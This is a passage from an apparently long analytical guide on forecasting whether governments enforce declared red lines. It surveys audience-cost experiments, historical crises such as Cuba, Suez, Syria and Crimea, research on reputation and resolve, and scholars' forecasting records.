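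Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat than when the president had stayed out. This difference grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active citizens. When asked for their reasons, respondents mentioned the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility and incompetence.

Because Tomz assigned the versions at random, the experiment is good evidence that people who notice an empty threat rate a leader lower for it. It is weaker evidence about real crises, in which presidents can explain themselves. Snyder and Borghard also think the survey format makes the broken threat more conspicuous than ordinary news coverage would. They describe similar experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in which audience costs were much smaller when the president could point to new information that justified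 the retreat.

Tomz also measured only one side of the inequality, the approval a president loses by backing down (a). A leader deciding whether to enforce a line weighs the consequences of retreat against those of war, and a president who loses 16 points by backing down may lose more by fighting. Trager and Vavreck (2011) made this criticism in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* and ran two large survey experiments that measured approval of the president after every possible outcome, including war. Tomz's result shows that a is greater than zero, but a forecaster also needs to know the loss from fighting to judge whether a is large enough to change what a leader does.

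At least in surveys, people in a threatened country seem to expect a foreign leader to lose support at home for making an empty threat. In October 2025, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans to consider a dispute in which a fictional Country A objected to an American base in a neighbouring country. In half the versions, Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force, and in all of them Country A did nothing. Respondents thought Country A's people would approve of their leader less after an empty threat than after no threat, by 28.6 percentage points. Before respondents learned the outcome, the share who thought an attack likely was 22 points higher after a threat from a democracy than after no threat, and 24 points higher after a threat from a dictatorship.

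The small gap between the two regimes was not statistically significant, which counts against Fearon's expectation that democracies have an advantage in making credible threats. The rise is also ambiguous, because a threat shows that the dispute matters to the threatener, and respondents might have taken the threat more seriously for that reason alone. The 22 points measure the rise in the share of respondents who called an attack likely, so a forecaster cannot add them to the estimated probability of an attack.

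In the experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), signals that would cost the sender something only after backing down improved credibility when the cost was high, but a low cost did no better than none. This threshold bears on small or vague commitments.

### What real crises show

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945. Using a standard catalogue of international crises, they classified every one involving the United States by the clarity of the threat and its outcome, and surveyed those involving other democracies. They then closely studied cases that should have favored the theory, with clear ultimatums or visible pressure on the leader to stand firm.

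They found no case in which the public opposed military action, the leader threatened it anyway, and the public then punished the leader for not following through. Such a case would have been the most telling evidence that the public punishes leaders for breaking a promise. Where leaders did suffer politically after retreating, the public had usually wanted a hard line before the threat, so it may have been punishing them for a weak policy rather than a broken promise.

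Their cases differ in how far they depart from the theory. In 1962 China stood firm against Indian threats, and the two countries went to war. In the Iran hostage crisis an American president backed down and the public punished him. In the Suez crisis of 1956, which had the clearest ultimatum of all, Britain backed down, and Snyder and Borghard judge that the public did not punish the government for it. (The prime minister, Anthony Eden, resigned two months later on grounds of ill health, so some readers will doubt that judgement.)

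An older case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a public commitment from that of existing domestic pressure. In 1898, during a confrontation with France over Fashoda on the Nile, the British government published its uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, and observers concluded that it had made it hard for itself to back down. But the British public was already incensed, and hard-liners in the cabinet were already pressing the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, who was inclined to be more flexible. Snyder and Borghard conclude that domestic opinion produced the commitment, not the reverse.

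They also draw on earlier work by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who studied threats in twentieth-century crises and found none that had created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders who issued unambiguous ultimatums almost always did so because they had already decided to fight, and some were looking for a justification to attack. That would explain why Chamberlain found no bluffs among explicit American ultimatums, and it would mean that issuing them did little to make enforcement more likely.

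The historian Marc Trachtenberg was similarly sceptical. According to *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, a set of course notes, he examined great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war, looking for signs that the adversary understood why a democratic leader would find it hard to give way. He is unconvinced that Khrushchev gave much weight to American domestic politics in the Cuban Missile Crisis. In a reply, the political scientist Slantchev lists among Trachtenberg's claims that opponents ignore leaders' commitments and that other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev objects that Trachtenberg attacks a claim that isn't part of the theory, which does not address whether democracies generate larger audience costs than other regimes.

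A more serious difficulty is that leaders who fear audience costs will avoid making threats they could be punished for abandoning. The historical record will then contain few punished retreats, even if the costs are large. Snyder and Borghard partly accept this objection but think it goes too far. They argue that the theory requires leaders to run some risk of punishment, and that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, so researchers can check whether those leaders were punished.

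Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to get around the problem statistically. They modeled countries as repeatedly choosing whether to start disputes, escalate or back down, and estimated each country's audience cost by finding the values that best matched how countries had behaved. The method uses threats that leaders avoided as well as threats they made, but its estimates are only as reliable as its model of how leaders reason.

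The case studies are the better evidence about motive, and they suggest that audience costs rarely decide whether a leader enforces a line. They cannot show that these costs are small in cases where leaders avoided making a threat. This gap matters less for forecasting than for the theory, because a forecast about a declared line concerns a leader who has already made the threat.

### Public and private threats

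If audience costs were the main source of credibility, a public threat should carry more weight than the same threat made in private. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) tested this on the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, in which the Soviet Union tried to force Western troops out of the city. Katagiri and Min digitised more than 18,000 declassified documents and used statistical learning to measure, week by week, what Soviet and East German officials communicated in public and in private, and how resolved the White House thought the Soviets were.

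Material actions affected the White House's assessment far more than statements did, and private statements affected it more than public ones.

Katagiri and Min's explanation is that public statements are noisy. The American service that monitored foreign broadcasts recorded more than 10,700 Soviet items on Berlin in those years, most of them meant for several audiences at once. A private message had one reader and one purpose. As an example, they cite October 1973, when the Nixon administration publicly raised the alert level of American forces during the Yom Kippur War. Many Soviet leaders thought the alert was an attempt to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

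The Berlin documents record what officials believed at the time, which is better evidence than a survey about a hypothetical country. But they cover only one crisis and one government's view of its rival. The Soviet Union, which made the threats, was a dictatorship, and Fearon expected dictatorships to have low audience costs, so the result does not rule out a larger effect for public threats by democracies. The documents show why the White House thought the Soviets were resolved, but not whether it was right.

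Survey evidence, however, weakly suggests that observers find public threats more credible than private ones. In *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, Takei (2024) asked 1,203 Americans how likely countries were to stand firm in a crisis. The study was a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of each case at once and estimates the effect of each. Both public and private threats raised respondents' estimates, and public threats raised them slightly more. The effect of a public threat also varied with domestic conditions, which Takei interprets as a sign that audience costs caused it.

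The two results are compatible because Takei's respondents each read a clear description of a threat, while officials in the Berlin Crisis had to find the threat among thousands of statements. A public threat may be slightly more convincing than a private one once somebody has noticed it, but much easier to miss or misread.

Private threats can also work because they let the target back down without being humiliated at home. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, uses a formal model to show that a private threat can therefore compel as well as a fully credible public one, despite its limited credibility. A forecaster who sees only public lines will miss some threats that worked and see a record tilted towards those that failed.

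### The commitment trap

In 2000, the political scientist Scott Sagan applied the lock-in argument to nuclear threats. The United States had long responded to the threat of chemical or biological attack with "calculated ambiguity", hinting at nuclear retaliation without promising it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, for example, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that he would pay "a terrible price" for using such weapons. Sagan argued that these hints create a commitment as well as expressing one. If deterrence failed, a president might feel compelled to use nuclear weapons to protect a reputation for keeping promises, even without ever having wanted to use them.

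President John F. Kennedy described a similar pressure in October 1962. On the day he learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, he told his advisers that he should have said a month earlier that the United States didn't care about them. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. His remark was about how Moscow would interpret a retreat, so it supports Sagan's argument better than it supports Fearon's argument about voters.

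Researchers later tested the domestic part of Sagan's argument on 1,001 American adults. Participants read social media posts by a fictional President Smith, who had intelligence that North Korea was about to launch a chemical attack. Depending on the version, Smith only reported the intelligence, promised an "overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options available, or threatened to use nuclear weapons. North Korea then attacked Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and Smith ordered either a nuclear or a non-nuclear response. Participants rated his handling of the crisis.

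When Smith responded without nuclear weapons, his approval after the vague threat did not differ significantly from his approval when he had made no threat, but it was significantly lower after the explicit nuclear threat. Participants who had read the vague threat approved of him less when he responded with nuclear weapons than when he responded conventionally, so a president who cared only about public opinion would have had no reason to escalate. Neither threat made participants more likely to favour using nuclear weapons.

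A second experiment tested whether people had missed the nuclear hint. Participants thought a nuclear response about as likely after the vague threat as after the explicit one, so they had understood the hint, even though they did not hold the president to it.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that voters force presidents to carry out vague threats. But Smith backed down only by using a different weapon, so it doesn't show how voters would have reacted if he had done nothing. Allies and enemies may also be less forgiving than voters. And a president who believes that backing down will be ruinous may carry out the threat even if voters would not have minded.

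### Clear demands and vague consequences

By a count from declassified papers, Kennedy's crisis involved eleven red lines. What happened to them complicates the common advice that a government should declare its red lines clearly and punish every crossing.

On 4 September 1962 Kennedy said that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put certain things in Cuba, including organised combat forces and offensive ground-to-ground missiles. The demand was fairly clear, but he left the consequence almost completely open. Khrushchev had approved the missile deployment that spring, so the warning came too late to affect his decision. When an American spy plane photographed the missile sites in October, Kennedy could choose his response. He had not promised to bomb the sites, so he could announce a naval quarantine of Cuba and demand the missiles' removal without breaking his word.

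The United States did not enforce the line against combat forces. About 41,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, far more than Washington realised at the time. Most of them left later, more because relations between Moscow and Fidel Castro soured than because of American threats. Whether "Kennedy's red line on Cuba" counts as enforced therefore depends on which item in his statement a forecasting question names.

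Whoever declares a red line has reason to make the demand clear and the consequences vague. A target that doesn't know what to avoid may cross the line by mistake. The declarer doesn't yet know how serious a crossing will be or how dangerous a response would be, so it gains by keeping several responses available. In sanctions data, threats that specified the demand succeeded more often, which fits the case for clear demands.

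Survey respondents find precise threats more credible than vague ones. Snyder and Borghard list several ways a leader can avoid carrying out a hedged threat. The leader can argue that the opponent's action was not of the type covered, that a concession elsewhere made a response unnecessary, that some minor measure fulfilled the threat, or that the real response will come later. Leaders who expect to need these arguments will tend to word their threats vaguely, so the wording helps observers predict enforcement.

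The crisis also suggests that a declarer can trade restraint for concessions if it moves quickly after a crossing. The violator has given the declarer a reason to act and doesn't yet know whether it will, so for a short time the violator's fear of retaliation is high, whatever the declarer has privately decided.

Kennedy did something like this on 27 October, when a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Four days earlier his advisers had planned to attack the site responsible if a U-2 was shot down, but Kennedy held back. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that pressure on the president to return fire was growing, and that American missiles in Turkey could be removed if the arrangement stayed secret. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

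How much the shootdown contributed is uncertain. Khrushchev's son gave it considerable weight, while Khrushchev gave it less in his memoirs. The concession over Turkey and the American military build-up also mattered. But the episode shows that a leader who declares a red line can benefit from its crossing without punishing it, as Obama arguably did after Ghouta.

A violator's fear is poor evidence that enforcement is coming, because it may reflect only uncertainty. If the declarer does not act early, the chance of enforcement probably falls quickly, since the declarer may trade the threat for something else. This second point is an inference from a few crises, and nobody seems to have measured how fast the chance falls.

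### Advancing around a line

When a line is clear, the target knows what it must not do and can infer what it may do. A state that wants nuclear weapons can often get much closer to them without plainly crossing a line.

At the United Nations in September 2012, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb and drew a red line across it. He said Iran must not finish accumulating the medium-enriched uranium it would need for one weapon, which analysts put at roughly 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, in gas form. Over the following year Iran kept producing the material but converted part of it to an oxide for reactor fuel, which kept the stock of gas below the limit. Iran also installed more centrifuges, including a faster model, which shortened the time it would need to make a bomb from a smaller stock. Iran did not cross the red line during that year, but the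 danger the line was meant to prevent increased.

Netanyahu's line covered only the size of a stockpile, and Iran exploited this by pursuing the same goal in other ways. States can also get around a line by hiding the work, as Algeria did with its reactor, so that the declarer learns of it only when it is nearly complete. They can relabel it, as the Soviet government did in September 1962 when it insisted that the arms it was sending to Cuba were defensive, and as India did in 1974 when it called its first nuclear test a peaceful explosion. Or they can proceed by steps so small that none seems worth a war.

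Declarers can close some of these gaps, but the fixes have drawbacks. A line drawn earlier in the process leaves an adversary less room to advance, but a government will be less willing to fight over an early and harmless-looking step. A vague line is harder to approach safely but easier for the declarer to abandon. Lines work best at natural boundaries that everyone can see, such as a border crossing or a nuclear explosion. A stockpile limit of 240 kilograms is not a natural boundary, so it is hard to persuade anyone that exceeding it by one kilogram justifies a war.

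If a target skirts a line, achieving its aim without crossing it, a tally may count the line as respected because there was no crossing to score. This would make the declarer's record look better than it is. Forecasters should therefore also ask whether the target will skirt the line and how the declarer would respond. That response is harder to predict than the response to a crossing, because no declaration covers it.

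### What a declaration adds to a forecast

Base rates for red lines come from declared lines, so they already include whatever effect a declaration has. A forecaster who starts with such a rate and then raises it because the leader "has said it in public" counts the declaration twice, which is probably the most common mistake.

The estimate can change if a declaration differs from the usual one. In the invented example of 100 red lines, the chance of enforcement after a crossing was 29%. Suppose that governments name a specific consequence 60% of the time when they will enforce a line and 30% of the time when they won't. A specific consequence then doubles the odds of enforcement from 29:71 to 58:71, which is a 45% chance. A vague consequence lowers the chance to 19%. Nobody has measured these two rates, but the evidence from Chamberlain and from Snyder and Diesing suggests that for explicit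 military ultimatums the true ratio between them is higher than two to one.

A forecaster whose base rate comes from disputes without any declared line has more reason to adjust for one, but only by a small amount. Surveys do show an effect, but it is hard to find in the historical record. The evidence supports adding at most a few percentage points for a public statement, compared with a private warning in the same words, and the Berlin documents support adding nothing.

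The timing of the declaration also matters. Research on audience costs mostly concerns threats made during a crisis, when the press is watching and the opponent has already acted. Many red lines were declared long before the crisis that tests them, and a target that crosses one has already discounted it. If the leader repeats the threat after the crossing, with a named consequence and a date, the new threat deserves more weight than the original line.

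A forecaster should also check whether the public wanted enforcement before the leader promised it. If it did, that preference predicts enforcement better than the declaration, which mostly reflects it. If it did not, the leader may have little to fear from backing down, since Snyder and Borghard found no leader who was punished for it by such a public. In September 2013 most Americans opposed striking Syria, so Obama could expect little punishment from voters for not enforcing his red line.

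## How do observers judge resolve, and does past behaviour predict it?

Since a public declaration adds little to a forecast, observers must judge resolve mostly from other signs, and they often read the same signs differently. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, flew to Taiwan after months of Chinese warnings. An editor at a state-run tabloid had raised the possibility of shooting down her plane. China left the plane alone, but after she departed it held unprecedented military exercises around the island and fired ballistic missiles into the surrounding sea. Some foreign observers concluded that Beijing was ready to use force over Taiwan, while others concluded that it would not follow through on its threats.

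Political scientists have surveyed people about which signs they use to judge resolve, and have searched the historical record for evidence of whether a state that backs down once suffers for it later. Most of this work measures beliefs about resolve, and fewer studies check whether those beliefs are right.

### What people look at

Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, ran a conjoint experiment on about 2,000 Americans. Respondents read profiles of two unnamed countries in a dispute and said which was more likely to stand firm. The researchers randomly varied each country's features, including its military strength, stake in the dispute, system of government, conduct in earlier crises and signals in the current one.

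In real crises these features occur together, so it is hard to tell which one an observer is responding to. The experiment assigns them at random, so its strong and weak countries are alike on average in every other respect. If respondents pick the strong ones more often, strength is the reason. Researchers call the difference in how often the two are picked the average marginal component effect. To take invented numbers, if respondents picked countries that had mobilised troops 58% of the time and countries that had done nothing 44% of the time, the effect of mobilising would be 14 percentage points. The size of an effect depends partly on how sharply the researchers made the profiles differ, so ranking features by effect size is only a rough guide to what matters in real crises.

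Respondents relied heavily on capabilities, stakes, costly signals and past actions, the factors that deterrence theory emphasises. Kertzer and colleagues therefore call ordinary citizens "intuitive deterrence theorists". The costly signals were public threats, which create audience costs, and troop mobilisations, which are expensive whether or not the country then fights. The effects did not vary with respondents' education or foreign policy preferences.

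In 2021, Kertzer and colleagues published a correction to a chart on the effects of having stood firm or backed down against an ally or an adversary, because its labels were in the wrong order. The results in the text were right, but anyone who copied figures from the original chart will have matched them to the wrong behaviour.

Respondents also thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies, the opposite of what Fearon's theory implies. A group of elite decision makers agreed with the public on this and on how to interpret costly signals. In a 2023 experiment led by Jonathan Renshon in the United States, Britain, Israel and South Korea, respondents thought autocracies were much more likely to carry out threats of force. However, the Americans whom Takei and colleagues surveyed in 2025 saw almost no difference between the two regime types. The belief that democracies are less resolved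 may also be mistaken. In Chamberlain's record of explicit American ultimatums, the United States carried out every one that was defied, though the record covers only one democracy.

### Feelings about the country making the threat

People may judge a country they know, and perhaps dislike, differently from "Country A". Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* by surveying 13,051 people in 11 countries around China between April and September 2022. Respondents imagined an accidental clash between their own country's forces and China's in a disputed area, with deaths on both sides. China demanded the arrest of the other side's commander and privately threatened economic punishment and, if necessary, military force. Respondents then estimated the probability, from 0 to 100%, that China would use force even at the risk of war, that it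 would inflict serious economic punishment, and that it would eventually back down if their country refused.

On average they put the chance of force at 64%, economic punishment at 64% and backing down at 47%. Using force to seize the commander and backing down from the demand almost rule each other out, yet their average estimates add up to about 112%. The answers are therefore better read as a rough measure of worry than as calibrated forecasts.

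Perceived strength mattered, as in the American experiment. Respondents who considered China militarily strong put the chance of force at 65.5%, against 59.8% for everyone else. Feelings toward China mattered about as much, with cold respondents putting the chance at 68.1% and warm respondents at 61.3%. Feelings made a much larger difference than perceived strength to estimates of whether China would back down. The cold group put that chance at 41% and the warm group at 55%, while those who thought China strong and those who didn't differed by about three points.

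The survey can't show whether disliking a country makes people see it as resolved or whether seeing it as resolved makes them dislike it. Either way, when two observers have the same facts about China's forces and interests, the one who dislikes China more will tend to see it as more resolved. A forecaster can check for this by asking whether their estimate would change if a friendlier government had the same forces and interests.

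Past behaviour had no detectable effect. China has used force or seized territory against India, Vietnam and the Philippines, but after controlling for other factors, people there rated its willingness to fight no higher than people elsewhere did. China often imposes economic punishments and has fought no large war in decades, yet respondents thought the two responses equally likely. With only 11 countries to compare, the test could have missed a moderate effect. A US alliance also made no difference to the expected chance of force. People in Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, which claim no territory or resources in the disputed waters, expected more Chinese resolve, by about four points. Chubb and colleagues take this as a sign that respondents considered China's greater stake.

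### The case that past retreats matter little

Leaders have often fought to protect a reputation. According to a 1965 US Defense Department memo, protecting America's reputation was 70% of the justification for staying in Vietnam. Mikhail Gorbachev acknowledged that concern for the Soviet Union's reputation was one of the main objections to leaving Afghanistan. Several scholars think these leaders were mistaken.

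In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) examined how German leaders judged British and French threats in the crises of the late 1930s. If leaders judged threats by the threatener's record, each Allied concession should have made the next threat less believable. Press found that German leaders believed the threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted in Germany's favour. He concluded that leaders in a crisis judge threats by the current stakes and military forces.

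Jonathan Mercer argues that observers attribute an adversary's behaviour to its character when it stands firm, which is unwelcome, but to circumstances when it backs down, so they don't expect it to back down again. He concludes that an adversary can earn a reputation for firmness but not for weakness. Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders drew no lessons about Europe or East Asia from American conduct in peripheral regions.

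Chamberlain tested whether a reputation for following through makes American threats more effective. If it did, as many commentators assume, the threats of a country that always follows through should work better over time, but the share of targets that conceded fell after the Cold War. Threats should also work better against a target that the United States has already punished. The United States bombed Libya in 1986 and clashed with its forces at sea, yet Muammar Qaddafi refused Obama's demand in March 2011 to halt his advance on Benghazi and held out through months of air strikes. This second test is weaker because a ruler whom Washington has to threaten again after bombing him is probably more stubborn than most, so his defiance doesn't show how the bombing affected everyone else.

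Press's case also shows how little beliefs can reveal about action. In 1939 German leaders, reasoning from the military balance, dismissed the Allied threat to fight for Poland. Britain and France declared war. (The reasoning may not have been purely military, either: that August Hitler told his generals that he had seen his enemies at Munich, and that they were worms.)

### The case that they matter

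The most direct statistical evidence on the other side comes from *Revisiting Reputation* by Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), who started from a dataset of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other, and whether the target had recently backed down in a dispute without using force. Their measure of a bad reputation is 1 in the year after a country backs down this way and falls by 0.1 each year until it reaches zero.

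Countries that had yielded the year before were more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as countries that had not yielded in ten years. This estimate adjusts for how many disputes the country had been in, because countries that are often in disputes both yield more often and face more challenges. Without that adjustment, they were over two and a half times as likely to be challenged. Most pairs of countries have no dispute in most years, so even a doubled risk is low for any one pair.

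The effect extended beyond the original dispute but was weaker there. Among countries that had not been party to the retreat, the increase was about 60%. Countries that backed down over territory were more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while retreats on other matters had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. Countries that had not won a fight in the past ten years were 50% more likely to be challenged than those that had won one the year before, but this difference disappears without the adjustment for how many disputes a country had been in.

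Yielding and being challenged may have a common cause. A government with a divided cabinet or an exhausted treasury might give way one year and be challenged the next because of that weakness, not because it yielded. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo control for national power, regime type, alliances and distance, and the effect remains when they compare each pair of countries only with itself over time. That accounts for lasting differences between countries, but temporary weakness could still explain the effect.

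Harvey and Mitton (2015), in *Fighting for Credibility*, argue that the critics Press, Mercer and Hopf refuted a theory no serious scholar holds, in which the last crisis alone determines whether the next threat is believed. They also doubt that cases from the early 1900s or from rivalry between nuclear powers apply to confrontations between the United States and a much weaker state. They argue that American conduct in Bosnia in the early 1990s shaped expectations in Kosovo in 1999, and that both informed what adversaries expected over Iraq.

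The two camps disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. In a reply on War on the Rocks, a foreign-policy site, Chamberlain grants that America's record of past behaviour probably influences potential adversaries, but she denies that the United States has to intervene in one country to coerce another. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, reject Thomas Schelling's judgement that the reputation gained in Korea was worth 30,000 American dead, at least as a guide for today, when the United States has no rival like the Soviet Union. The two camps still disagree about how much a reputation earned in one conflict affects others, and what losses are worth bearing to protect it.

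### Before a crisis and inside one

Both sets of findings could be true if reputation matters mostly before a crisis starts. A government deciding whether to challenge another has little evidence besides the other's record. Once the crisis begins, it can watch troop movements and read diplomatic messages, so it relies less on that record.

The Falklands War is the clearest example. Before Argentina invaded the islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain would negotiate, citing its record since the Suez Crisis of 1956 and its abandonment of 600,000 British subjects in Rhodesia. After the invasion, Argentine officials kept saying that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, but they no longer cited its record. A historian who read only documents from the crisis would find no direct sign that reputation had mattered.

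Saddam Hussein's doubt that the Americans would go as far as overthrowing him fits the same pattern. Chamberlain treats this doubt as separate from the credibility of the threat, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that it was a matter of reputation. Saddam had watched American forces leave Lebanon after the 1983 bombing, stop short of Baghdad in 1991 and leave Somalia after 1993, and had seen Washington's reluctance to risk casualties over Kosovo in 1999.

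The drawback of this argument is that evidence from inside crises can't refute the claim that reputation matters. If leaders cite the past, that supports the claim, and if they don't, its defenders can say that the past had already shaped the leaders' view of the opponent's interests. The claim therefore has to be tested mostly with statistical work on who gets challenged.

It also assumes that the new information is strong. Suppose an observer puts the chance of enforcement at 50% for a declarer with a clean record, and that a past retreat halves the odds, lowering the chance to 33%. If the declarer then does something 30 times as common before enforcement as before a retreat, the two estimates rise to 97% and 94%, and the record hardly matters. If the new sign is only twice as common before enforcement, they rise to 67% and 50%, and the record matters as much as before. These numbers are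 invented, but they show why a vague statement during a crisis shouldn't lead an observer to disregard the declarer's record.

Argentina and Saddam both drew on their opponents' past behaviour to predict the response they would face, and both were wrong. Britain sent a task force and retook the Falklands, and the United States occupied Baghdad.

### What the Syrian retreat did to American credibility

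After Ghouta, Obama and his advisers said repeatedly that a strike was needed partly to protect American credibility. Commentators including Stephen Walt cited the work of Press, Mercer and Hopf to argue that fighting for credibility made no sense. When Obama did not strike, many people predicted that adversaries elsewhere would doubt American threats, and some of them later blamed the retreat for Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014.

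The evidence for that chain of events is thin. Chamberlain reports direct evidence that Vladimir Putin saw Obama's restraint as prudent, not as a sign of weakness. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, five years before the retreat, so the retreat isn't needed to explain Russia's use of force against a neighbour. Nobody can know what Putin would have done if the United States had launched missiles at Syria.

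Contrary to the usual account, Harvey and Mitton argue that Assad and Putin accepted disarmament because they judged the risk of an air campaign too high, and that they took that risk seriously because of the American record in Iraq. On 3 September 2013, before they accepted, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee backed a draft resolution that gave Obama up to 60 days for strikes, with another 30 if required, and American warships stayed in the eastern Mediterranean. The vote and the warships were visible at the time, however, so Press could explain the same concession by present power and interests. Harvey and Mitton also counted the disarmament as an impressive success, a judgement that is harder to maintain since hidden weapons were found in 2026.

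The case for lasting damage is somewhat stronger with Assad, because his forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. But by Harvey and Mitton's count, the United States had already failed to respond to 11 chemical attacks before Ghouta. His regime therefore had plenty of reason to doubt the red line before Obama turned to Congress, and it is hard to say how much the events of September 2013 added to that doubt.

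Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, who argue that reputation matters, call the Syrian red line episode ambiguous because Assad did agree to give up his chemical weapons. Their statistics don't settle the question, since they measure how much a state is harmed by clearly giving way to an opponent. The safest conclusion is that any damage to American credibility outside Syria was too small for anyone to have shown it convincingly.

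### Leaders, states and conduct at home

Khan Shaykhun also raises the question of whether observers attach a record to the state or to its leader. If they attach it to the state, Obama's retreat gave Assad reason to expect no strike in 2017, but if they attach it to the leader, the retreat was weak evidence about Donald Trump, who struck within days.

In their statistical analysis, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country that had backed down faced about the same added risk of challenge whether or not the leader responsible was still in power. Danielle Lupton argues that leaders also acquire reputations of their own, and that their early conduct in office counts heavily because the impressions it creates are slow to change. In 2018 Renshon, Dafoe and Huth offered a way to combine the two views, arguing that a leader's personal reputation matters more when the leader has more influence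 over policy. On that reasoning, the personal reputation of a president who can order a strike alone should matter more than that of a prime minister who needs a cabinet's agreement.

Observers may also learn from what a leader does at home. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* describes how Soviet officials reacted when President Ronald Reagan dismissed striking air traffic controllers in 1981. It argues that domestic choices are most informative when their costs resemble those of an international crisis. The strike is reasonably comparable to such a crisis because Reagan accepted disruption to carry out a threat, whereas a fight over a tax bill would be less informative.

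Leaders also differ in how much they care about reputation, and this may predict enforcement better than past behaviour does. Jimmy Carter resisted repeated calls from his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to fight for reputation, while Bill Clinton often cited reputation in crises. Obama later said that dropping bombs to prove a willingness to drop bombs was "just about the worst reason to use force". An observer who had known in August 2013 that he held this view would have given less weight to the argument that he had to strike to avoid looking weak.

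### Which signs predict action

A sign can influence everyone's beliefs and still be a poor guide to what the declarer will do. The political scientist Vesna Danilovic compared interests with reputation as predictors of whether a great power's threat to protect another country would succeed, and found that interests predicted better. Success means that the challenger was deterred, so this is only indirect evidence that the defender would have fought. The evidence on the main signs is uneven:

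| Sign | Do observers rely on it? | Does it predict enforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| The declarer's stake in the dispute | Yes | Probably; Danilovic's result is indirect support |
| Military strength | Yes | Partly; it limits what the declarer can do, but misled Germany in 1939 |
| Mobilising forces | Yes | Uncertain; American preparations in 2013 were real and no strike followed |
| An explicit ultimatum that names force | Yes | Strongly, in the American record |
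| Past retreats | Yes among Americans; past conduct had no clear effect in the survey on China | They predict new challenges; whether they predict another retreat is unclear |
| Autocratic government | Often | Little sign of it |
| The observer's dislike of the declarer | Yes | No reason to think so |

A past retreat may make a declarer more likely to stand firm, contrary to what observers expect. Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic found that, among long-standing rivals, countries that had backed down in one crisis were more likely to start a later dispute, which is consistent with trying to repair a reputation. In 1975, weeks after the fall of Saigon, President Gerald Ford responded aggressively when Cambodia seized the American container ship *Mayaguez*, to show resolve after Vietnam. A challenger who had considered only the retreat would have expected him not to respond.

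A forecaster should therefore lower the estimated chance of enforcement because of a past retreat only when that case closely resembles the present one, with the same kind of issue, the same opponent and preferably the same leader. The reduction should be smaller if the base rate comes from lines that targets chose to cross, since that rate already reflects part of the declarer's record.

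## How accurate have scholars and intelligence analysts been?

Some of the forecasts that foreign policy specialists have made about the use of force can be scored for accuracy. The clearest scholarly record comes from the Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project at the College of William & Mary, which polls international relations scholars at American universities. Intelligence agencies release far less, but researchers have scored several years of forecasts by one Canadian unit.

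### Crimea, February 2014

TRIP opened its first "snap poll" on the evening of 24 February 2014, days after Ukraine's president fled Kyiv. One question was whether Russian military forces would intervene in response to the crisis. Of the 905 scholars who answered, 126 (14%) said yes, 520 (57%) said no and 259 (29%) said they didn't know (Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues, 2014, *TRIP Snap Poll I*). The poll closed late on 27 February, and the next day Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol, in Crimea.

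Expertise on the region did not help much. Among the 27 respondents who mainly studied Russia or Eastern Europe, 12.6% said yes, which is three or four people. A political scientist writing for Good Authority, a site where scholars comment on the news, reanalysed the data to include people with Russia or international security as a second specialty, and this larger group did slightly better than everyone else. Scholars at the 25 top-ranked institutions did worst, along with self-described Liberals, whose school of thought puts the most weight on international law and institutions. But this was a single event, and the political scientist warned that anyone who expects military intervention in every crisis would have predicted it correctly.

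American intelligence also missed it. On 26 February two US officials told CNN that military intelligence saw no immediate sign of preparations for an offensive, and the next day a senior intelligence official described the Russian movements as exercises.

Scholars in the same poll also forecast enforcement directly, and on this question most were right. Eighty-eight percent thought the United States would not use force if Syria missed the June 2014 deadline for destroying its chemical weapons, and 4% thought it would. The destruction ran past the deadline, and the United States did not strike the Syrian government over it.

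### The winter before the full-scale invasion

Between 16 December 2021 and 31 January 2022, TRIP asked about Ukraine again, polling respondents on whether Russia would use military force in the next year against Ukrainian forces or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating. Of 378 answers, 56% were yes, 20% no and 24% don't know (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, 2022). An earlier article by the pollsters, *Poll* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Powers and colleagues, 2022), found the same split in the first 362 answers.

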